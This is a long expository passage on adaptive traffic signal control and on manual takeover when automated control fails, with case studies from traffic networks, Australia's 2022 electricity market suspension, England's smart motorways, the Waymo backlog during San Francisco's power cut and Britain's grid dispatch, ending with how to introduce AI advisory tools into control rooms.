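The National Academies found that about 90 percent of agencies with at least 50 adaptive junctions would install their system again, compared with 47 percent of those with fewer. The National Academies suggest this is because large users have more staff and get more attention from vendors. Satisfaction could also lead agencies to expand, since one that likes its first 20 junctions is more likely to buy another 50.

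Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues (2018) found similar staffing problems in a later survey, reported in *Federal Highway Administration Research and Technology Evaluation Final Report*. In autumn 2015 they surveyed signal managers, including 71 whose agencies had bought adaptive control or were installing it. Of these, 66 percent were satisfied, but only 37 percent had dedicated staff to running the system regularly, and 32 percent had trained their staff comprehensively. Seventy-six percent said they had installed it partly because money had become available, but a grant for equipment may not cover an engineer to look after it five years later.

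The lower satisfaction figure doesn't show that opinion worsened between the surveys, because the samples were different and only 17 percent of the people invited to the 2015 survey replied.

The most recent national figures come from the 2023 survey that the U.S. Department of Transportation published in 2025. They suggest that local agencies with adaptive control rely on it more than state districts do. Among those that had adopted it, 45 percent of local agencies used it at a quarter or more of their junctions, compared with 14 percent of state districts. The published summary gives no figures for satisfaction or for systems that agencies had switched off.

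### An on-off test in Mesa

Agencies usually evaluate adaptive control by comparing traffic before and after installation. Months can pass between the two measurements, and traffic may change for other reasons, such as a school term ending or a shopping centre opening. An on-off test avoids much of this problem by switching adaptive control on and off on the same streets. About a third of the evaluations in the National Academies' survey used this method. Permission can be hard to get, because switching off an expensive new system looks like deliberately making traffic worse.

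In autumn 2012, Mesa, Arizona, agreed to a test that alternated the adaptive system SCATS at random with ordinary coordinated timings, which used cycles of 100 or 110 seconds. *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Gettman, Fok and colleagues, 2013) describes the test, which covered a handful of junctions near a freeway where SCATS had been running for over a year. The detailed schedule lists 45 days with SCATS off, but the report's summary gives only about 30. The researchers measured journeys with test cars and Bluetooth detectors, counted vehicles with tubes across the road, and recorded data from the signals.

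Neither SCATS nor the ordinary timings performed better overall. On seven of the eight test routes, the average drive took 2 to 16 seconds longer with SCATS, and on the other it took 20 seconds less. With 17 to 30 drives per route in each mode, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Several routes had more predictable journey times under the ordinary timings. The city wanted traffic to flow smoothly in both directions on the main road, and neither system achieved this. The report is inconsistent about which direction SCATS favoured.

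SCATS did better on throughput. At one counter on the main road, 3,000 northbound vehicles passed sooner with SCATS on, whatever the starting time. According to the researchers' fitted line, a volume of traffic that took three hours to pass under ordinary timings took about nine minutes less with SCATS. They credit the control system, but over three hours a junction can't pass more cars than arrive. The chart covers only eight days close to Christmas, so a difference in the number of shoppers could account for some of the gain.

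At one busy crossing, pedestrians kept the side street's green going longer than its cars needed, and queues built up on the main road. The researchers thought SCATS should have lengthened the cycle to clear the queues, but it didn't, and they couldn't establish why. Most of the staff who had bought and installed the system had left or retired. Those who remained were reluctant to change the settings because the signals seemed to be working acceptably.

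Leaving SCATS on was reasonable because the test found that neither option was much better than the other. But the staff made that decision without understanding the system well, and they would have struggled to correct it if conditions had changed.

### Why the baseline decides the benefit

A test near Jacksonville, Florida, seems to show a much better result. Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Arterial Corridor Improvements and Traffic Management Plans in Florida*, studied 4.1 miles of road with 14 signals on a commuter route to the Mayport naval station. The state had installed an adaptive system called InSync in March 2019. The researchers drove the route on two days in March with the system on and two days in April with it off.

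The average southbound journey time fell 21 percent, from 12.9 minutes to 10.2, while the northbound time fell 4 percent, from 8.95 minutes to 8.56. Elefteriadou and colleagues suggest that northbound traffic gained little because the old timings already suited it.

Their figures for individual junctions support this explanation. The table gives average delays for southbound drivers in the afternoon peak.

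| Junction | InSync off | InSync on |
|---|---|---|
| Mazama Road | 99 s | 0 s |
| Fairway Villas Drive | 31 s | 1 s |
| Plaza Road | 138 s | 0 s |
| All the others together | 59 s | 159 s |
| Total | 327 s | 159 s |

Three junctions caused most of the delay under the old timings, and InSync almost eliminated it there. Delays at the other junctions rose by 100 seconds in total. The old timings held main-road drivers at Plaza Road for over two minutes and probably needed correcting anyway. An engineer might have achieved much of the gain by retiming those three junctions, for far less than the $65,000 per junction that agencies in the National Academies' survey paid on average for adaptive control.

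The test is also weaker than Mesa's, since it covered only four days, in two blocks three weeks apart. Some of its traffic counts are dated 2016 and 2017, so they may not reliably show that equal numbers of cars used the road in both modes. The southbound improvement is probably real, given its size, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

Elefteriadou and colleagues list recalibrating the old system before a comparison as good practice. Gettman and colleagues make the same point about the field as a whole. Evaluations can correctly report very different gains depending on the plans used for comparison. Some reported 90 percent fewer stops because they compared adaptive control with badly outdated plans, while others found modest gains over freshly optimised ones.

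Suppose drivers at a junction wait 60 seconds on average under a neglected plan, 45 seconds after an engineer revises it, and 42 seconds with adaptive control. A vendor can truthfully advertise a 30 percent reduction, but 15 of the 18 seconds saved come from replacing bad timings. Compared with the revised plan, adaptive control cuts the wait by only about 7 percent. According to the National Academies' report, it is hard for an adaptive system to improve any measure by more than 10 to 15 percent if the previous signals were well maintained.

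But a newly revised plan is not quite a fair baseline either, because its timings become outdated as traffic patterns change. American agencies typically revise their timings every three to five years. If delay under the revised plan grows by 4 percent a year, it will be 51 seconds after three years. An adaptive system whose delay stayed at 42 seconds would then be 17 percent better. Its delay might grow too, since 21 percent of users in the National Academies' survey thought their system's performance had declined since installation.

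A sensible comparison of adaptive control with signal timing plans therefore assumes the maintenance the agency will actually do. A city that revises its plans every year has little to gain from adaptive control on a road with predictable traffic, while one that hasn't revised them for a decade could gain a lot if it maintains the new system better than the old one.

### Mercer Street and the people on foot

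An on-off test can only compare what the researchers measure. At the Mesa crossing, a longer cycle would have helped drivers on the main road but made pedestrians wait longer. SCOOT and SCATS normally optimise for vehicles. Pedestrians affect the signal timings through minimum crossing times and the push button, but their waiting time isn't included in the delay that the optimiser is designed to reduce.

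In 2017 Seattle installed SCOOT adaptive signal control at about 30 junctions around Mercer Street, a congested route between a freeway and a district full of offices. Pedestrians complained about long waits to cross.

The size of the problem follows from the cycle length. Suppose the walk signal shows for g seconds in each cycle of C seconds, and a pedestrian arrives at a random moment. The chance of arriving too late for the current walk signal is (C − g)/C. Those who do wait (C − g)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the average for everybody:

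average wait = (C − g)² ÷ 2C.

With a 15-second walk signal, lengthening the cycle from 90 to 150 seconds raises a pedestrian's average wait from about 31 seconds (75² ÷ 180) to about 61 seconds (135² ÷ 300). The longest wait rises from 75 seconds to 135, and many people will cross against the light before then.

Longer cycles let more vehicles through because the lights change less often, and each change leaves a few seconds in which nobody moves. If a cycle loses 16 seconds this way, a 90-second cycle leaves 82 percent of the time for traffic and a 150-second cycle leaves 89 percent. With the longer cycle, the junction can handle about 9 percent more vehicles, but pedestrians wait almost twice as long. On a road that is already over capacity, 9 percent may be enough to stop the queue from growing, so there is a case for the optimiser's choice. The city should decide whether that is worth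 an extra 30 seconds' wait for everyone on foot, but leaving pedestrian delay out of the software in effect settles the matter in favour of drivers.

A signal policy that Seattle introduced in 2021 favours automatic walk signals in the districts where most people walk, so that nobody there has to press a button. Where a button is required, someone who arrives a second after the green begins may have to wait a whole cycle, even though there was plenty of time to cross. The formula above assumes that the walk signal comes up every cycle, so the real average wait can be considerably longer at crossings with a button.

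An automatic walk signal doesn't shorten the cycle, though. The direct way to limit pedestrians' waits is to lower the maximum cycle length. If the city wants an average wait below 40 seconds with a 15-second walk signal, the formula gives a maximum cycle of about 108 seconds. SCOOT can then optimise the cycle length below that limit. Counting waiting pedestrians and including their delay in the objective would be more flexible, but engineers would need detectors at the kerb and would have to decide how many seconds of a driver's time equal one of a pedestrian's.

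### Why agencies switch systems off

Five of the 45 agencies in the National Academies' survey had mostly or entirely shut down their adaptive systems. Their explanations were brief, and the National Academies concluded that several problems had usually contributed to each shutdown.

| What the agency reported | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Badly laid out detectors and other operational problems | Poor installation or upkeep |
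| Budget cuts, reassigned staff, and construction work that removed many of the detectors | Poor upkeep, partly beyond the engineers' control |
| Operational problems; the agency returned most signals to ordinary coordinated timings | Unclear |
| The system didn't work with ramp metering | Sound judgement about a goal the optimiser left out |
| No operational benefit, plus hardware and software problems | Sound judgement, if the agency measured the benefit properly |

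Ramp metering uses signals on a freeway's entrance ramps to let cars on a few at a time. If the signals on nearby streets send a large group of cars to a ramp whose meter is holding traffic back, the queue can spill into the street. An adaptive system that can't account for the meter may improve traffic at its own junctions and still make the whole trip slower. As on Mercer Street, the problem was mainly that the system's goal was incomplete, not that it miscalculated.

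None of the five agencies gave distrust as its reason, but it may still have played a part. "Operational problems" could include staff never accepting the system, and engineers who can't explain a controller's behaviour are likely to give up on it sooner when something breaks. According to Radin and colleagues, the Federal Highway Administration, which promotes adaptive control in the United States, believed that states were abandoning their systems because they hadn't understood the cost and labour involved before buying. It began to require a structured planning process for systems bought with federal money.

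The five short answers suggest that poor upkeep explains more of the shutdowns than distrust does, but they are little evidence, and upkeep and judgement are easy to confuse. Once construction crews have torn out the detectors, the engineer on duty is right to switch to fixed timings. This isn't under-reliance, because the controller's timings are probably wrong without the detectors' measurements. The agency may still deserve criticism for not replacing the detectors over the following two years.

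Some agencies switch adaptive control off for part of the day. One in the survey used it only when traffic was heavy, because ordinary vehicle-actuated signals, which respond directly to waiting cars, reacted faster at quiet times. The National Academies suggest that agencies that don't run their systems around the clock may lack full confidence in them. This agency, though, seems to have known fairly precisely what its system was good for, which is closer to what Lee and See meant by well-calibrated trust.

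An agency unsure whether adaptive control is worth keeping can test it fairly cheaply. It should first repair the detectors and update the fixed plans, so that the test doesn't compare two poorly maintained systems. It can then switch between adaptive control and the fixed plans on random days for a month or two, measuring the effects on side streets, buses and pedestrians as well as the main road. If adaptive control shows no benefit on anything the city cares about, switching it off saves the cost of running it. Gettman and colleagues' tools can collect much of the necessary data from the signal controllers, though some measurements would require extra detectors.

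### Google's advice and controllers that learn

Google's Green Light leaves the signals under the city's control. Its software uses driving data from Google Maps to infer how a junction's lights behave and where drivers stop unnecessarily. It recommends a change, such as a different offset between two junctions. A city engineer reviews the recommendation and enters it in the existing signal system if it seems sensible. Google later measures the effect from the same kind of data.

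Approval is practical here because the recommendations concern plans that will run for weeks or months. A junction with a 90-second cycle goes through 960 cycles a day, or 86,400 in three months. If an engineer spends half an hour checking a three-month plan, the review takes about 0.02 seconds per cycle. However, a revised fixed plan can't respond to a crash on the day it happens.

In 2023 Google reported early results for Green Light from 70 junctions in 12 cities, including Seattle. It said the system could reduce stops by up to 30 percent and emissions at junctions by up to 10 percent. These are Google's own estimates for the best cases. The gains also depend on how good the old timings were, as they did at Mayport.

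The headline figures for Green Light leave out how often engineers reject its advice. A city could easily record this, but the rate would mean little without the reasons, as with overrides in a grid control room. Rejections would be particularly informative where the engineer knew about something that driving data don't contain, such as a school crossing, a bus lane or a crowd walking to the station. An independent on-off test that counted pedestrians and bus passengers would be more informative about Green Light than either the acceptance rate or Google's measurements of drivers.

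Other developers want software to learn signal control and then act directly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many timings, usually in a simulator first, and receives a score after each. It gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher scores. A typical score is

reward = −Σ wᵢ × dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the delay to one group of road users and wᵢ the weight the designers give it. If the weight for pedestrians is zero, the program can learn to keep them waiting for as long as its limits allow, and more training will only make it better at this.

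Such controllers have been slow to come into use on real roads. Radin and colleagues mention one that a private company was still developing with the University of Toronto at the time of their evaluation, though research on it had begun in 2007. In Britain, the company Vivacity began using a reinforcement learning controller to run real junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020, starting with a small trial.

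A learned controller is harder to inspect than SCATS, and even SCATS made a decision in Mesa that specialists couldn't explain. Engineers can still apply most of the same controls from outside, such as setting minimum greens and a maximum cycle, keeping the conflict monitor, and switching to a fixed plan when something looks wrong. They can also run an on-off test without understanding how the controller decides. But a test over a few ordinary weeks may not include a flood, a stadium evacuation or a failed detector, and a learned controller could behave quite differently in conditions that weren't in its training. Engineers would have to create some of those conditions, in a simulator or by disconnecting a detector on a quiet night, before leaving the junction to run by itself.

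## Taking over by hand when the automation fails, and handing back

When a controller fails, operators have to take over right then, often while something else is going wrong, whereas an engineer who switches off an adaptive signal system can pick a quiet day to do it.

On grids and roads alike, the work runs in roughly this order:

1. Recognise the loss. The controller may have stopped, or it may still be running but producing decisions nobody can use.
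2. Drop to a fallback plan, such as fixed signal timings or a preset list of prices.
3. Ration human attention. A control room with enough staff to supervise a controller rarely has enough to replace it, so operators must choose which decisions to make themselves and which to leave on old settings.
4. Restore the controller in stages, checking its output before relying on it.
5. Confirm that nobody has left anything switched off, as an analyst at MISO did with the state estimator's automatic run in 2003.

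### Price caps and missing generators in Australia

In June 2022, AEMO directed close to 5,000 megawatts of generation by hand, about a sixth of peak demand in eastern Australia, although its dispatch software had not broken down. AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022) describes what happened. (The NEM is the National Electricity Market, which covers the eastern and southern states.)

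The trouble began with a real shortage. By 14 June about 6,600 megawatts of large power stations were out of service, coal deliveries had fallen short, gas was scarce, and cold weather had raised demand. Prices rose enough to trigger a safety rule, which caps a region's price at A$300 per megawatt-hour when its five-minute prices add up to more than A$1,359,100 over seven days, an average of about A$674. Queensland crossed the threshold on the evening of 12 June, and New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia followed the next evening.

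For many plants, $300 per megawatt-hour did not cover running costs. Wholesale gas in Victoria was also capped, at $40 per gigajoule. At that price, a turbine that burns 10 gigajoules per megawatt-hour spends $400 on fuel to earn $300. Owners who ran under an AEMO direction could claim compensation, so waiting for a direction might cost them less than offering to sell. According to a speech by AEMO's chief executive, owners declared roughly a quarter of the mainland's generating fleet unavailable.

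The cap also weakened other responses to the shortage. On 10 June, before the cap applied, large customers had cut about 630 megawatts of demand at the evening peak. With prices capped at $300, they had less reason to do so. The cable from Tasmania stopped carrying power north on 14 June because prices in Tasmania could rise far above the capped price in Victoria.

The Australian Energy Council, an industry association, argued in *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022) that the capping rules were designed for different circumstances and had failed the industry. The timing supports this, since owners withdrew capacity as soon as the caps applied. But the caps can't explain the broken plants or the missing coal, and the industry had an interest in blaming the rules. The AER, Australia's energy regulator, investigated the withdrawals because generators must have reasonable cause for any action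 that forces AEMO to issue a direction.

| Date in June 2022 | Capacity directed (MW) | Notices to companies |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3,500 | 37 |
| 14 | 4,900 | 30 |
| 15 | 4,900 | 48 |
| 16 | 3,800 | 46 |
| 17 | 2,500 | 110 |
| 18 | 4,600 | 71 |
| 19 | 2,700 | 16 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 25 |
| 21 | 1,100 | 30 |
| 22 | 900 | 26 |
| 23 | 0 | 38 (cancellations) |

(AEMO gives two figures for 14 June and two for 17 June, 200 megawatts apart. The table uses the ones that match its state-by-state numbers.)

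A direction to generate doesn't produce power immediately. At about 06:00 on 13 June, Queensland ran short of power, which the forecasts had not predicted. Over the next hour and a half AEMO directed 938 megawatts of generation, but several of the plants needed time to start. For about an hour the line from New South Wales carried more than its secure limit, by as much as 387 megawatts. If Queensland's largest generating unit had failed then, voltage could have collapsed. Operators could have cut off customers instead, which takes about 15 minutes, but they expected the directed plants to relieve the line almost as soon.

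### Why the market could not run alongside the manual orders

AEMO's operators still used the dispatch software to carry out their directions, entering each one as a constraint. These constraints began to conflict with each other and with the grid's limits. In the three-plant example, the line from plant B can carry at most 30 megawatts, so no dispatch can satisfy both that limit and an order for B to run at 50 megawatts.

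The software first tries to resolve such a conflict by relaxing a constraint. If that fails, staff have to resolve it by hand to establish a price. AEMO normally does this for one or two five-minute intervals a year, and had not needed to at all in the previous twelve months. In June it had to do so for about 200 intervals in three days. AEMO's *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022) adds that at times up to half of all intervals were affected, or six an hour. If each took an analyst 20 minutes, that would have occupied two analysts full time.

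The pricing rules made the problem worse by prolonging the $300 cap that was keeping generators away. When AEMO ordered generators to run, it had to calculate what each price would have been without those orders. The grid would often have run short without them, so the calculated price was the market maximum of $15,100 in 56 percent of intervals in New South Wales. These hypothetical prices counted towards the seven-day total that kept the cap in force. By 15 June, Queensland's total had passed $9.7 million, about seven times the threshold.

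The market's forecasts also became unreliable, because AEMO could not enter all its directions far enough ahead. Generators with little fuel used those forecasts to decide when to run, and AEMO used them to see where supply would fall short. As the forecasts got worse, AEMO issued more directions, which made the forecasts even less reliable.

Operators entered limits to control how individual plants ran, but the software overrode those limits when a line was overloaded or reserves were low. To keep control, operators from about 16 June mostly used a different entry, meant for plants that have stopped following instructions. It fixes a plant's output at the last measured value, and the software plans around that value.

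AEMO suspended the market in every region at about 14:00 on 15 June. The dispatch software kept running, but prices came from a preset schedule that AEMO updates weekly. A scheduling team planned generation by hand for the next 24 hours. Every day, staff rang plants with limited fuel and tried to tell owners by early afternoon what the next day might require. To save time, AEMO gave priority to warnings of serious shortages and issued fewer of the mildest ones.

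No customer lost power involuntarily, though AEMO says this came very close to happening. This is AEMO's own account, but an involuntary power cut would be hard to hide. However, owners held back more usable capacity under the suspension, with between 6,000 and 11,000 megawatts withheld on 21 June, when preset prices applied, compared with between 1,000 and 3,000 on 13 June. Manual control was therefore probably adding to the work that operators had to do by hand.

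### Bringing the market back in steps

During the suspension, about 2,500 megawatts of generation returned to service. The preset prices could not exceed $300, so the seven-day price totals fell as the extreme prices dropped out. The caps ended in South Australia at 04:00 on 22 June and in the other three states a day later.

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) first ran the normal pricing calculation in parallel for 24 hours without using the results. They looked workable, so AEMO began using them at 04:00 on 23 June, while the market suspension was still formally in force. It then monitored the market for at least another day. Before lifting the suspension, it wanted few intervals that needed manual repair, a manageable number of directions, and confidence that the crisis would not return within 24 hours. The suspension ended at 14:00 on 24 June.

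One error occurred on the morning of 23 June, when the market published a price of zero for every service that keeps frequency steady. The dispatch software had calculated the prices correctly, but the program that copied them to the market's database failed when the market was suspended while prices came from normal dispatch, a combination that existed only during the handover. The parallel run had tested whether the software could calculate prices, but apparently not whether the correct prices would reach the market.

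AEMO told traders at 07:11 that the prices were wrong, and from about 09:00 software replaced them automatically. AEMO worried that suppliers would withdraw if the zero prices continued. Staff corrected prices by hand as far back as 08:05, but AEMO concluded that it had no legal basis to change those from the four hours before that. Its automatic flags for incorrect inputs did not catch the fault, and AEMO says they could not have.

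### Montgomery County's signals on the wrong plan

AEMO's operators still had working software to carry out their orders. In Montgomery County, Maryland, engineers lost the link between their central computer and the county's roughly 750 traffic signals. The trouble began early on Wednesday 4 November 2009, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic signals fixed after two painful days* (2009).

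The signals stayed on, each running by itself on the timings for quiet periods. The computer normally lengthened the green lights for rush hour and kept neighbouring signals synchronised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery computers snarl morning commute again*. A conflict monitor would not have detected a fault, because every signal was showing a legal sequence.

Green lights that are slightly too short can cause long queues. Suppose a lane can pass 1,800 cars an hour while its light is green. With 40 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, it passes 800 cars an hour. If 850 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 50 cars an hour, and after a two-hour rush it holds 100 cars and is about 700 metres long. A rush-hour plan with 60 seconds of green in a 120-second cycle would pass 900 cars an hour and leave no lasting queue.

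If crews could have changed the timings at the roadside, the county would have had to choose where to send them. Suppose it had 20 crews, each able to reset four signals an hour. They would need more than nine hours to reset all 750, by which time the rush would be over, but less than 40 minutes to reset the 50 worst junctions, provided the county already had a list of them. Rush-hour plans and a clock in every cabinet would have been better still, because each signal could then have changed plans without the computer.

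The repair took until Thursday evening. The Washington Times (2009) reported that engineers had restored the connection and most signals were responding, but crews still had to deal with individual signals that were not. A working central computer therefore did not show that the whole system was back.

The county had known that the system was ageing. The Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009) reported that the failed equipment was more than 25 years old and that a $34 million modernisation, approved in 2007, was under way. The failure sped up the work. The Washington Examiner's *New Montgomery County traffic system replaces room-size computer* (2012) reported that the new system was in place by June 2012, three years earlier than planned. Council member Floreen (2009), in *What’s the Story with the Lights?*, called a committee meeting on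 the causes and on the county's response, which had included free buses. Free buses are a sensible fallback when nobody can fix the signals quickly, although they are delayed by the same traffic as cars.

### Outages on England's smart motorways

On some English motorways, drivers use the former hard shoulder as an ordinary lane. If a car breaks down there, radar alerts an operator in a regional control room, who checks it on camera, lowers the speed limit on the overhead signs and closes the lane with a red X. If the software fails, this process no longer works, although traffic may look normal.

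At about 08:30 on 22 February 2023, the traffic management system failed across most of the network for about two hours. Highways News' *National Highways investigates Smart Motorway outage* reports that detection of stopped vehicles failed on parts of five motorways. Operators couldn't set message signs or switch off a red X already showing.

The signs therefore stayed as they were. A red X left over a cleared lane would cause delay, but a missing one over a new breakdown could be fatal. Operators could not correct either, so National Highways, the government company that runs these roads, relied on extra patrols and its cameras, which still worked, according to Highways Magazine's *National Highways urgently investigates smart motorway tech crashes* (2023). The company said it did not believe there had been any injuries or incidents. Two hours without a known injury is weak evidence that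 the fallback was adequate, because serious crashes are rare over such a short time anyway.

The cameras can fail too. On 2 April 2025, National Highways lost its cameras nationwide, except those in two tunnels, and then all its emergency roadside telephones. The outage lasted three and a half hours, according to the *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) by the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). The list of affected equipment did not include radar or signs, but operators normally use the cameras to confirm radar alerts. If the radar and signs had failed at the same time, patrols would have had to find and confirm most incidents themselves.

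The regulator's figures for motorways where every lane is in permanent use show a mixed trend:

| Outages | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 146 | 207 |
| of which unplanned | 104 | about 116 |
| National Highways' own systems | 120 | 73 |
| Total | 266 | 280 |

Unplanned outages make up a smaller share of power failures, which ORR welcomes because National Highways can prepare for planned ones. The number of unplanned outages still seems to have risen slightly. The fall in system outages is more encouraging, but ORR warns that it may be due to chance. The two years are also not fully comparable, because roadworks forced National Highways to switch off much of its equipment in 2024 and early 2025.

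The number of outages is a poor measure of the danger to drivers. In 2024 the median outage lasted about four hours, but a few very long ones raised the mean to nearly 13. One lasted 28 days but affected only eight devices at one place. Another, in January 2024, lasted eight hours and affected 187 signs and signals in the east of England. ORR's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2025) found that National Highways could not systematically measure the effects on drivers and had to investigate each outage separately. A year later ORR reported that the company was routinely collecting better data on every outage.

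A record of affected devices also matters during an outage. Operators with four patrols to send out should know whether a failure has hit eight detectors or 187 signs.

### When every request arrives at once

A company can also run short of human attention when its automation keeps working but sends requests for help too often. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in a spike, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

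A simple queue shows how quickly this can happen. The numbers here are invented. Suppose ten people each answer a request in half a minute, so together they can handle 20 a minute, and 12 arrive in a normal minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in only about one minute in 90, and staff soon catch up. Now suppose a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute for half an hour. The backlog is

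(60 − 20) × 30 = 1,200 requests.

The last car in the queue waits an hour. When requests return to 12 a minute, staff can handle only 8 more a minute, so clearing the backlog takes another two and a half hours. In total, the half-hour disturbance keeps all ten people fully busy for three hours.

Doubling the staff would cut the longest wait to 15 minutes, but most of the staff would have nothing to do on other days. It would be cheaper to make one decision for many cars. If a supervisor could confirm a district-wide power cut and let cars there cross without asking, and this removed 80 percent of the requests, 12 a minute would remain and no backlog would form. Waymo later did something close to this. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company began updating its whole fleet to give the cars more context about regional power cuts.

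The order in which staff answer also matters. An analysis published by Stanford CIS notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard to organise if the system treats each car as a separate case. If the mobile network fails, staff can't help at all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut took out mobile networks as well as traffic signals.

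Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. This is a reasonable demand, because one decision for all the cars would be much riskier in an earthquake, when they may face a cracked bridge that is unsafe to cross even slowly, than at a dark junction, which they can usually cross safely at low speed.

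The same calculation applies to a grid control room. AEMO's staff could easily repair two intervals a year, but not six an hour. An organisation should base its emergency staffing on how many decisions a single event could require at once, because the average day is a poor guide to that number.

### Withdrawing and relaunching bulk dispatch in Britain

Taking over by hand is easiest when the old method is still in use. On 12 December 2023, Great Britain's grid company, National Grid ESO (now NESO), introduced bulk dispatch, the one-command tool on its Open Balancing Platform. It withdrew the tool that month because of technical problems, according to Energy Box, and relaunched it on 8 January 2024.

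The control room could withdraw the new platform quickly because the older dispatch programs were still running and engineers had been using them every day. NESO's slides (2024) show that it planned to revert to those existing systems if the platform's data centre failed. The slides also list a "High Price Fix" in the software released on the day of the relaunch, which suggests that prices were part of the problem.

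The relaunch also covered only part of the control room's work, so a second failure would have been easy to contain. About half of the dispatched battery volume went through the new platform in the weeks that followed. Modo Energy's *How are individual batteries performing in the Open Balancing Platform?* (2024) found that weekly battery volume was 47 percent higher in the eight weeks after the relaunch than in the eight weeks before. That increase is probably larger or smaller than the tool's actual effect, by an unknown amount, because the earlier weeks included Christmas and the first, brief launch.

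Reverting to manual dispatch would be much harder now. Before the tool was launched, National Grid ESO (2023) said that engineers could issue two or three instructions a minute to individual units. In June 2026 the control room took an average of nearly five balancing actions a minute. Unless manual dispatch has become faster, engineers who lost the tool could issue only about half that many instructions, and would have to direct them to the largest plants.

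NESO's *First stages of Open Balancing Platform go live* set out a plan for the new platform to replace the old programs by 2027. By then NESO also intends to run it in two data centres. This protects the control room if one building loses power, but both centres could contain the same software fault, which is why a second server did not help FirstEnergy in 2003. NESO would be safer if it kept a simple, separate dispatch tool, even one that handled only a few dozen large units.

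Before relaunching any tool, operators also need a list of what they changed while it was off. Someone may have blocked a plant, held its output constant or entered a false demand figure to make the old system work. Software can log each change with an owner and an expiry time. The relaunch is finished when the list is empty, which may be hours after the main screen returns to normal.

### Practice and lost skill

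The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) raised the longest-standing objection to relying on manual takeover, which is that skills deteriorate when people don't use them. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Someone who has only watched the automation for years may have become a beginner again. They also have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

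Real failures are too rare to keep people in practice. If AEMO shared two manual price repairs a year among 20 people, each would do one about every ten years. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields three decades after Bainbridge's paper and found that the difficulties it described remained, even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

Drills are the obvious way to prepare operators to take over by hand. After the 2022 suspension, AEMO recommended that market companies keep training operators for rare conditions such as price caps and suspensions. National Highways also gets some practice from planned maintenance. In *National Highways*, Holden (2023), a minister, told Parliament that its traffic management software was off overnight on 28 January 2023, with extra patrols on the roads. It used extra patrols again when the same kind of system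 failed 25 days later. The practice may have helped, but the failure came in the morning rush rather than at a quiet hour known in advance.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's argument to training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. For example, a team that has often rehearsed a complete loss of its software might be slow to recognise a case like Australia's, in which the software kept running but gave unusable results.

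The failures in this section support Bainbridge's argument less than one might expect. AEMO's staff had no recent practice at repairing prices, yet they kept the power on, and a shortage of time limited them before any lack of skill did. Training would not have let Montgomery County's engineers retime 750 signals through a broken link, or let ten people answer 60 requests a minute. Skill mattered more in Ohio in 2003, where operators without simulator training had to work out from scattered telephone calls that their alarms had failed.

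Drills are worth more if they measure how much work staff can handle by hand as well as refresh their skills. A control room can rehearse the worst hour of the year on a simulator, with the cameras or forecasts missing and one person absent. It can also switch off a live tool at a quiet time and record how many decisions the staff manage, how long they take to notice the loss, and what they forget to switch back on.

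Testing how well engineers can dispatch batteries by hand need not cost much. NESO estimated that skipping batteries and plants cost £2.9 million a month in 2025, or about £4,000 an hour. If an hour of manual battery dispatch doubled that cost, NESO would pay roughly another £4,000 to learn how many of its five instructions a minute its engineers could still send.

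## Bringing AI advice into the control room

When operators lose a controller they depend on, they have to do its work by hand within minutes. Losing an AI tool that only gives advice is much less serious, because the operators are still doing the job themselves. Finding out what is wrong with the tool therefore causes little disruption during the advisory period.

### Four steps and a test for each

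A careful company first tests the tool on old data, then runs it on live data without showing the results to anyone on shift. After that, it shows operators the advice, and only later lets the tool act by itself in some cases.

In offline replay, engineers feed the tool records of past days and compare its recommendations with what operators did. The tool must receive the data as they stood at the time, including any mistakes. For TenneT's controller in January 2019, that would mean the frozen 723 megawatts rather than the corrected flow. Engineers also need a simulator, because the records only show the results of the actions operators took. But the simulator may share the tool's errors. If both use a network model that lists a dead line as in service, as MISO's did in 2003, a plan that relies on that line will pass the replay.

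A clean replay proves less than it seems to. If a tool makes no serious mistake in n independent cases, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

at 95 percent confidence. A year has 8,760 hours, which would put the limit at 0.03 percent. But neighbouring hours are so alike that 365 days is a fairer count, and the limit is then 0.8 percent, or one bad day in about 120. Engineers should add rare cases on purpose, such as a frozen reading or two lines lost in a storm.

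In shadow running, the tool receives live data while operators work without seeing its output. This exposes late and missing data. AEMO's parallel run in 2022 missed a fault in the program that copied prices to the market, so a shadow run should include every step up to display on a spare screen. Experienced operators can then compare the tool's plans with the ones their colleagues used, without knowing which is which.

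Advisory mode is the first real test of how people respond to the AI. Google's Green Light already works in this mode for traffic signals. The company needs to compare operators with and without the advice, and to find out what they do when the advice is wrong. It can plant bad recommendations in a simulator, but never on the live grid. Suppose eight operators each receive five bad recommendations among many good ones, and together they reject 36 of the 40, or 90 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 77 to 96 percent.

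A company can also use records from advisory mode to judge whether operator approval is worth the wait. Suppose 10 of 20,000 recommendations were wrong, operators caught 4 of them, and each uncaught error costs $20,000 on average. Approval then saves $4 per recommendation, so if waiting for a person costs $10 per recommendation, the company should let the tool act without approval.

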